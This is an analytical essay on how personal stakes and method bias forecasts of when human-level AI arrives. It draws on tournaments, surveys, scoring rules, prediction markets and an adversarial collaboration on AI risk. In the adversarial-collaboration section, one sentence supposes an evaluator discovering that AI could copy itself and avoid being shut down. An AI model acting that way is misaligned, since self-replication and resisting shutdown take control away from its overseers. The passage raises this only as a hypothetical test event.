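In the MIRI dataset, Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions of human-level AI whose dates had passed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. All 15 were too early, but until human-level AI arrives, any list of failed arrival dates will contain only early ones, whatever the forecasters stood to gain. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 1990 has failed, but nobody can show yet whether someone who said 2090 was just as wrong.

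Armstrong and Sotala noticed "an uncanny similarity" between the horizons of the failed predictions and those of the whole dataset, and inferred that newer predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that predictions with short horizons fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person says AI is ten years away, another says twenty and a third says thirty. By 2012, six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of the six had a ten-year horizon and only one had a thirty-year horizon, even though the mix of horizons was the same each year. So if the failures have the same mix of horizons as the whole dataset, newer predictions must have had shorter horizons than older ones.

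However, when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found that they had very similar horizons. That is some evidence that forecasters weren't responding to what they had learned in between. But a forecaster can also reasonably give the same horizon for decades. Someone who thinks each year brings a 2% chance of the decisive breakthrough will always say that AI has an even chance of arriving within about 34 years.

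Only the predictions made before 1980 look more optimistic than the rest. There are six of them, and horizons as short as theirs would occur less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the later ones. Yet when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. This figure is rough because Michie apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years. Still, his respondents presumably had similar careers and funding at stake to the people who made public predictions, which suggests that publicity shortened the early forecasts more than personal interest did.

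Nobody has sorted the 15 failures by what each forecaster stood to gain. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) comes closest to such a comparison, with a pair of case studies. In 1955, four leading scientists proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems, and were badly wrong. Ten years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade.

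The Dartmouth group had a reason to sound hopeful, because they were writing a proposal, but they also had good reasons for confidence. Computers could already do mathematics that only very able people could do, and nobody yet had reason to think that understanding English would be much harder. Dreyfus, the outsider whose view looks better in hindsight, was not entirely disinterested either, because he argued that AI researchers needed ideas from philosophy, his own subject. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that anyone judging by credentials at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group.

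### What company leaders said would happen by now

Recent predictions come with closer deadlines. Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", now scores AI predictions every year on LessWrong. In *2025 in AI predictions* she graded 12 that concerned 2025. By her verdicts, nine expected too much of AI, one expected too little, one was partly right and one was correct. These six include the best-known names:

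| Forecaster | Prediction | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| Victor Taelin, 2024 | His company will have AGI, defined as proving theorems as well as he can, by the end of 2025 | False |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False |
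| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system will solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct |
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | AI will probably still fail at some simple word puzzles | False, because she underestimated progress |

The three company heads in the table all erred in the direction that suited them. Whether Amodei was wrong depends partly on what counts as writing code, since Taylor rejects the number of lines as a measure. She also warns that a list like hers is not a fair sample, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Four of the nine overestimates came from pseudonymous posters with no obvious company to promote, so a financial stake isn't necessary for this kind of error.

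Some of the missed forecasts were also less wrong than they looked. In September 2026, about eight months after McLau's deadline, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven famous mathematics questions known as the Millennium Prize problems. Its AI agents had found the solution. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus has built his reputation on doubting AI, so he too erred in the direction of his interest.

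Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. As a rule of thumb, things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd also has a stake, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030 and looks better if bold predictions hold up, but he marks several of his own forecasts as much too slow.

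His rule can't cover predictions that haven't come true yet. Nobody can measure how late Musk's prediction for 2025 was until people agree that an AI smarter than any human exists, so the typical delay may grow. Other deadlines are close. Musk's deadline for digital superintelligence is the end of 2026, and Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

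### Forecasters with less to gain were further off

If company leaders' interests were the main source of error, people without those interests should have forecast more accurately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

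| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

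AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters and AI experts had both expected this to take longer, and the superforecasters, few of whom had careers in AI, were further off.

Both groups were too optimistic on the same tournament's questions about climate technology, and experts more so, which suggests that the experts didn't simply know more. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters' forecast, and the actual amount was a tiny fraction of either.

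On both AI and climate, the domain experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. A consistent tendency to expect more of one's own field would produce this pattern, whether it comes from hope, salary or the beliefs that led people into the field. But there were only two climate questions, so the pattern could also be a coincidence.

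An earlier contest gave a similar result on AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, MMLU and two other tests for each of the next four summers, as he describes in *AI forecasting two years in*. Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the predictions of Steinhardt and Metaculus users were the most accurate. Machine-learning researchers' predictions had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. They had nothing obvious to gain by this, so the most likely explanation is that they expected things to stay roughly as they were, a habit that works well in geopolitics but badly for AI tests.

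LEAP's experts also expected much slower progress than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast in 2025 was that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might take a doctoral student days. The public's median forecast was 50%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems in a programming test by the end of 2026 and 33% by 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the jump may be weaker evidence of AI's overall progress than the percentages suggest.

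The median LEAP expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found wide disagreement on this, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The Navier–Stokes solution doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, because it favoured the right outcome, but it came much sooner than the forecast implied. If the yearly chance were constant, 60% over 15 years would mean:

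1 − 0.4^(1/15) = 0.06, or about 6% in the first year

AI researchers had been more pessimistic still. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054. That was about 28 years too late, even though their profession gains funding and prestige when people expect a lot from AI. Caution about exaggerating might explain some of this error, but the researchers were answering a survey and didn't have to defend their dates in public. Todd, who was more hopeful than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

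AI researchers don't always underestimate the pace of progress, however. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their predictions after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall.

The case that almost everyone underestimated AI also has a weakness that mirrors the problem with the MIRI dataset. If AI reaches a milestone years before a forecast date of 2030 or 2040, the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too optimistic until the date arrives. So people who judge distant forecasts early will mostly find ones that were too slow. The tournament and Steinhardt's contest avoid this problem because the deadlines for their questions have passed, and their results also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI.

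The groups' errors therefore roughly match their interests. Company leaders were a little too early, experts too late and superforecasters later still. But inside knowledge and selection could produce the same order without any bias. Superforecasters are also not a neutral standard for measuring other people's bias, since moving Schmidt's forecast about mathematics towards theirs would have made it worse.

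### The same forecasters err in both directions

If forecasters overestimate some things and underestimate others in the same survey, their stakes can't be the whole explanation, because their salaries and shares are the same for every question.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI and were early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so they had reasons both to expect fast progress and to hope for slow progress.

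| Question | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too low |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Much too high |

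The revenue error is especially hard to reconcile with the theory that enthusiasm makes people exaggerate. These respondents probably expected more of AI than almost anyone, yet they predicted barely half of what the companies would earn. Epoch AI says this was mostly because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold, and because the survey's starting figure was already out of date. The error about public opinion went the other way, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimated how much other people do.

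An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Forecasters could win money for accuracy, but they still underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and, more recently, AI companies' revenue, so they haven't simply underestimated capability and overestimated economic effects. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or jobs by now, and there hasn't been one. Anyone who had assumed that fast technical progress would quickly change the economy would have been too early. Amodei's warning about unemployment will be a much better test of whether company leaders exaggerate these effects, but its deadline is around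 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario also erred in both directions. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. For example, the group had expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but it reached that value by October. They slightly underestimated its revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when it was about $20 billion. By November 2026, the main surprise was how much AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup had reached a level the scenario had predicted for five months later.

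The team assigned these grades itself, and forecasters can be poor judges of their own record. Volunteers who assessed Ray Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found them surprisingly good, but Armstrong and colleagues report that Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate.

Self-grading is also a problem for the State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field that has published the longest record of this kind. Between 2018 and 2025 it made 69 predictions, each for the following 12 months, and it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024 scored them at 75% for what AI companies would do and 63% for research, but only 38% for investment and geopolitics. The report says its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single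 model within a year, which happened later. But it also wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade, an error that people promoting AI would be unlikely to make.

### Why success at short range may not carry over

There is only weak evidence that forecasters who predict next year's test scores well are also better at forecasting AGI. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100, including those caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore couldn't use short-range accuracy to decide which view of the distant future was more credible.

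The survey for 2025 had similar results on timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421. Her 2020 estimate for human-level AI now looks much too late, though she had four more years of evidence when she took the survey.

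One reason is that two people can agree on next year and still disagree about how far away AGI is. Suppose they both think that the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months, starting from eight hours. One believes AGI will exist when AI can do a month of work unaided (160 hours), and the other thinks it will take ten years of work (20,000 hours):

160 ÷ 8 = 20, or 4.3 doublings, which take 2.2 years

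20,000 ÷ 8 = 2,500, or 11.3 doublings, which take 5.6 years

Their forecasts for next year's tests would be identical, and so equally accurate, but their dates for AGI would be more than three years apart. Epoch AI gives the real example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, whose AGI forecasts have differed by many years, largely because Erdil thinks test scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is. Forecasters' stakes may therefore have the most influence on their views about what AGI requires beyond high test scores, since test results are least helpful there.

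Progress may also stop being so regular. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people predict fairly well when a goal needs only effort and money, but not when it needs new ideas. They observed that mathematicians seldom even try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. The researchers who said 2054 are an example of how wrong such a guess can be. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, years of accurate forecasts about computing power and test scores won't reveal when someone will have it.

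Even forecasters who follow the evidence closely revise their arrival dates by much more than their short-range errors would suggest. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when progress was slower than in their scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A fixed interest in early or late dates would not by itself produce moves in both directions.

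The tournament's next results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. It is one of the few cases in which both groups have given a probability for something close to the arrival of AGI.

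## Which methods for reducing bias would work on AI timelines?

Most proposed remedies treat only one of three problems. A forecaster may privately expect AGI in 2045 but tell investors 2030, and would need a reason to be honest. Another may sincerely believe in 2030 because they hope to live to see AGI, and would need help noticing how that hope has affected their forecast. Finally, a survey that mostly reaches enthusiasts will give a skewed average even if the answers are honest and careful, so the researchers need to question different people. Many remedies also depend on checking forecasts against results, which nobody can yet do for AGI.

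### Paying forecasters to be honest

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The Brier score was one of the first proper scoring rules, which reward honest answers. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) traces these rules to meteorologists in the 1950s.

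In practice, forecasters' pay rarely depends only on the score. Suppose the founder of an AI start-up believes there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. Someone charges the founder $1,000 times the Brier score, but investors are also listening, and each extra percentage point the founder states is worth $4. If q is the founder's real belief, p the stated probability, s the size of the penalty and b the reward for sounding confident, then:

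expected payoff = b × p − s × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

The payoff is highest where one more point of exaggeration costs as much as it earns, which is at:

p = q + b ÷ 2s = 0.2 + 400 ÷ 2,000 = 0.4

The founder therefore says 40%, twice what they believe, because they would lose $80 on average by answering honestly and only $40 by exaggerating. A professor who fears looking like a crank has the opposite incentive. If the professor also believes 20%, and each extra point costs them $4 in reputation, they will say 0%.

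A bigger penalty would help, but keeping the exaggeration down to one percentage point takes a penalty 50 times the outside reward. If sounding certain is worth $10 million to a company, the penalty would have to be $500 million. Delay also weakens the penalty. If the founder won't pay for 20 years and discounts future money at 5% a year, the $1,000 penalty is equivalent to $377 today, and the founder's most profitable answer rises to about 73%.

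Surveying experts anonymously is usually cheaper than paying them enough to outweigh what they gain from a biased forecast. Anonymity reduces that gain to close to zero because investors can't reward an answer they can't trace, so even a small payment for accuracy then favours honesty. A prize for only the most accurate person would undermine this by encouraging bold guesses, as it does among economists who forecast growth.

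These methods don't correct sincere bias. Suppose hope has raised the founder's real estimate from 20% to 35%. Even with no investors listening, the founder will honestly report 35%, which is also the answer with the best expected Brier score given that belief. A long series of scored forecasts could eventually expose the error, but in laboratory experiments, paying people for accuracy did little to reduce wishful thinking.

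### Training, teams and the case against your own date

The largest trials of ways to improve sincere forecasts came from a geopolitical tournament among five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from the winning group, which randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. Some volunteers learned to recognise common biases, average several estimates, and start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Some worked in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. The group also put the most accurate 2% of volunteers together in elite teams.

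All three methods improved accuracy. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. The researchers later found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11% over four yearly tournaments. These gains are useful but not huge, since a 10% improvement lowers a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18.

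There is solid evidence that training improves forecasts of short-term geopolitical events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Tetlock (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events, and finds that their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. But the outcomes of all 199 events were known within two years. The volunteers also had little to gain from outcomes such as the fall of a foreign ruler, so the trials don't show that training helps people whose investments or hopes depend on the answer.

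Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for such distant questions, because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. They acknowledge that better methods may improve only forecasts one to five years ahead.

Reference classes are also easier to use for a railway than for AGI. A planner can look up hundreds of finished railways, but an AI forecaster has to decide which past cases are similar. The mathematician Laplace's simple rule for events that have never happened implies that, after n years without success, there is a 50% chance of success within another n + 1 years. Counting from the Dartmouth summer project in 1956 gives 2097, while counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 2041. A forecaster who wants an early date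 can choose the 2012 start and sincerely think the choice was technical.

To make such choices harder to hide, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in ways the forecasting model ignores, and asking whether the model would still have worked. They thought Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have held under most changes as long as there was a market economy and no great catastrophe. Robin Hanson's model, which predicts a coming technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, clashed with many plausible views of how societies develop. This check can't establish who is right, but it shows which assumptions a predicted date depends on.

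Considering the opposite may work better against bias from a personal stake. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides became more convinced of their views even when told to be fair and unbiased. People who instead asked themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result did not become more extreme. In Babcock and colleagues' mock lawsuit, having plaintiffs and defendants list the weaknesses in their own case removed most of the gap between the two sides.

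Neither experiment involved a distant event, but both methods can be used before an event happens. Someone who predicts AGI for 2030 can write down the most likely reasons it still won't exist in 2040, and someone who predicts 2070 can explain how it might arrive by 2032. Forecasters can also ask whether a disappointing test result would have seemed equally flawed to them if it had been impressive, which is harder and probably more useful.

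Armstrong and Sotala also recommend breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that have answers. They note that people estimate fairly well how long a project will take if they aren't working on it. If that also holds for AI, researchers should ask engineers when a rival laboratory will reach a goal, as well as when their own will.

### When averaging helps

Pooling many forecasts removes errors that differ between forecasters, but not errors they share. For an average of independent forecasts:

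typical error² = shared bias² + spread² ÷ number of forecasters

Suppose forecasters' dates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 15 years, and all the forecasters are also biased three years early because they have read the same exaggerated company announcements. One forecaster's typical error would be 15.3 years. Averaging 100 forecasts would reduce it to 3.4 years, and averaging 10,000 would reduce it only to 3.0. If half of the 100 forecasters were biased three years early and the other half three years late, the biases would cancel, and the average's typical error would be 1.5 years.

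A panel needs members with conflicting interests, such as shareholders in AI companies and academics with rival methods, more than it needs many members. The proportions matter too, because if three quarters of the panel predicted a date three years too early and the rest predicted one three years too late, the average would still be a year and a half too early. Researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each group, and nobody knows the size of each group's bias well enough to base the weights on it.

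Weighting people by past accuracy is the usual solution, and it worked well in the geopolitical tournament. The winning group's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, according to *Research summary prediction polling*. For AGI, it would give extra weight to people who are good at short-range forecasting, but short-range accuracy has so far been little help in identifying whose long-range views to trust.

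### Bets on a world where money may not matter

A bet makes forecasters pay for exaggeration, and no researcher has to set the penalty. But transformative AI could change what the winnings are worth. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra $1,000 will matter much less than it does now, and if AI kills everyone, the winner can't collect. So even people who sincerely expect AGI soon have little reason to bet on it.

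Prediction markets have the same problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and let v be the value of an extra dollar after AGI, compared with its value if AGI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, a trader who thinks AGI has probability q should pay at most:

price = q × v ÷ (q × v + 1 − q)

A prediction market contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035 will sell for only 17 cents if every trader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then but expects money to be worth a fifth as much afterwards. Someone reading the price as a probability would conclude that traders think AGI is unlikely by 2035.

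Personal stakes can also raise the price someone will pay. A translator who expects to lose their job to AI might value an extra dollar twice as much if AGI arrives as if it doesn't, and so pay 67 cents for the same contract as sensible insurance. But the translator and the rich shareholder would then pay very different prices even though both put the probability at 50%.

Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect afterward if he is right, but he can use the money if he is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Over 13 years, that is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which is an unremarkable rate. Someone who needed cash might accept those terms without expecting the world to end, so we can infer little from the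 bet about the probability Yudkowsky would give.

Bets about next year's test scores or company revenue avoid the problem, because the money will almost certainly still be useful when the bets are settled. They are good for exposing people who exaggerate near-term progress, but they don't test whether that progress will lead to AGI.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Some researchers have tried to reward accuracy without waiting for the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best guess about its median is their own best guess about the truth.

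To test this, the researchers asked 1,284 members of the public in early June 2021 to predict things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. They offered one group prizes for the lowest Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery unrelated to accuracy. The first two groups' main forecasts were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group's. When the scoring also covered the ranges people gave around their forecasts, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the Brier group.

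This is encouraging, but AGI forecasting lacks a crucial feature of the experiment. The superforecasters had been promised a prize for being right about events less than four weeks away, so participants who tried to match them were indirectly trying to predict those events correctly. If two panels predicted each other's AGI forecasts, neither would be trying to match an actual outcome.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that three forecasters asked about pandemic deaths over the next century could all win by answering zero. They argue that a large enough prize and the presence of a forecaster known to be conscientious would draw the others towards a careful answer. They also acknowledge that people who expect their peers to be biased might report the biased answer, and they propose recruiting forecasters with strong records to prevent this. But forecasters with strong records in geopolitics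 have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. A panellist who had learned from this and now expected transformative AI in 2032 would still earn more by answering 2045 if they expected the other panel to do so.

The method would therefore discourage unusual biases and reward common ones. It could stop one shareholder on a mixed panel from giving a self-serving date, but on a panel of shareholders it would penalize anyone who didn't give one.

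### What LEAP's scenario question asked

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, uses a related method in which a later vote by the panel decides what counts as the right answer. In the 2025 survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and news coverage repeated that description.

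Those are different things. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

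0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

The question actually asked for a share of the votes. Suppose an expert gives the first case a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to vote "rapid" in that case and 20% in the second. The best answer under squared error is again 36%. If the survey penalised the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. The expert might correctly give either answer, depending on a scoring rule that most respondents probably never thought about.

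Many respondents may not have noticed what they were being asked. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell how many people gave their own probability and how many predicted how a panel would vote. In its corrected report, the institute says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

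Its researchers chose this wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A question about the scenarios might therefore never have an agreed answer, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the wording makes even a stubborn panellist useful, because someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a sensible prediction about everyone else. But titotal replied that researchers can't use one number to separate what people expect of AI from what they expect of the panel, and suggested asking for both. Researchers could then score the prediction about the panel and read the forecaster's own view directly.

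Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was too fast to be the lowest option. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, although Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. If the slow scenario made respondents think of fast progress as normal, it could have raised their answers for the faster scenarios. Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that people who expected even slower progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Only testing a second version of the question, with a slower scenario as the lowest option, could show whether the wording affected the answers.

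LEAP's AGI date also depends on when the panel later agrees that AGI exists. The wording is clearer, but panellists with a stake might be slow or quick to agree, and forecasters have to allow for that. Interested parties can also dispute how a survey is summarised. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to a LEAP summary that described superforecasters as "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in AI not replacing superforecasters, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

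### Eight weeks of argument

If bias survives because people never properly hear the other side, a long and well-organised argument should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

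| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Most of the small change in estimates came from the worried group, and some of it was unrelated to the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

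Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain this, since both groups could summarise them well. The researchers also asked both groups to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an evaluator such as METR discovering that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

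The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to timelines. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields this century, but their dates for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. If the groups had debated only when AI would match human ability, they would have missed most of this disagreement.

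The experiment doesn't show whether personal stakes caused the gap, because everyone kept their job, friends and reputation throughout. Learning that their own peers had changed their minds was one of the events that would have changed both groups' views most. That could reflect loyalty, but the researchers think it more likely that people would take such a change as a sign of important news. The experiment also had no control group, so the researchers can't say how much views would have shifted without the discussions.

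Adversarial collaborations in other fields change minds more often, but not reliably. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. A joint experiment could settle many of those disputes, but no experiment can settle when AGI will arrive, so the main benefit for AI timelines would be finding out exactly where two forecasters disagree.

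### Disclosure, anonymity and independence

Asking forecasters to declare their shares and grants can backfire, because disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar after hearing from an adviser who had seen it up close. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses and didn't disclose it, and about $24 when they had to disclose it.

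Disclosure apparently made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and they may also have wanted to offset the scepticism they expected. The guessers discounted what they heard, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $17 when advisers hid the conflict and $18 when advisers disclosed it.

An executive who begins an interview by disclosing their shares might feel entitled to exaggerate how soon transformative AI will arrive, and the audience wouldn't know how many years to add to the date. Disclosing financial stakes to researchers in a confidential survey would avoid this problem, because respondents would have no audience to exaggerate for.

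Removing authors' names can help reduce readers' own biases. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. If that isn't possible, they suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether the argument becomes more or less convincing. This works only if the prediction comes with an argument. If it is just a date, such as "2029", hiding the forecaster's record and interests removes useful evidence. A reviewer could first grade the argument without knowing who wrote it, then learn the author's name before deciding how far to trust any claims that can't be checked.

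Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and spread across universities, governments and charities. They cite two cases in support. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta specially tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public ranking, but released a substantially different version.

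Independence from AI companies does not remove every stake. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped recruit the worried group. Complete separation from the companies has also become hard. An outside body has to get its evidence about unreleased models from them, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories share internal data with regulators or a trusted consortium. Even their report was drafted mostly by language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with people directing and checking the work, though nothing suggests that this changed its conclusions.

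### Which remedies come first?

No method for reducing bias has both strong evidence that it works and a good fit to predicting a distant, one-time event. The methods below are ordered more by fit than by strength of evidence, because a method that needs hundreds of known outcomes can't do much to improve predictions of when AGI will arrive, however well it works elsewhere.

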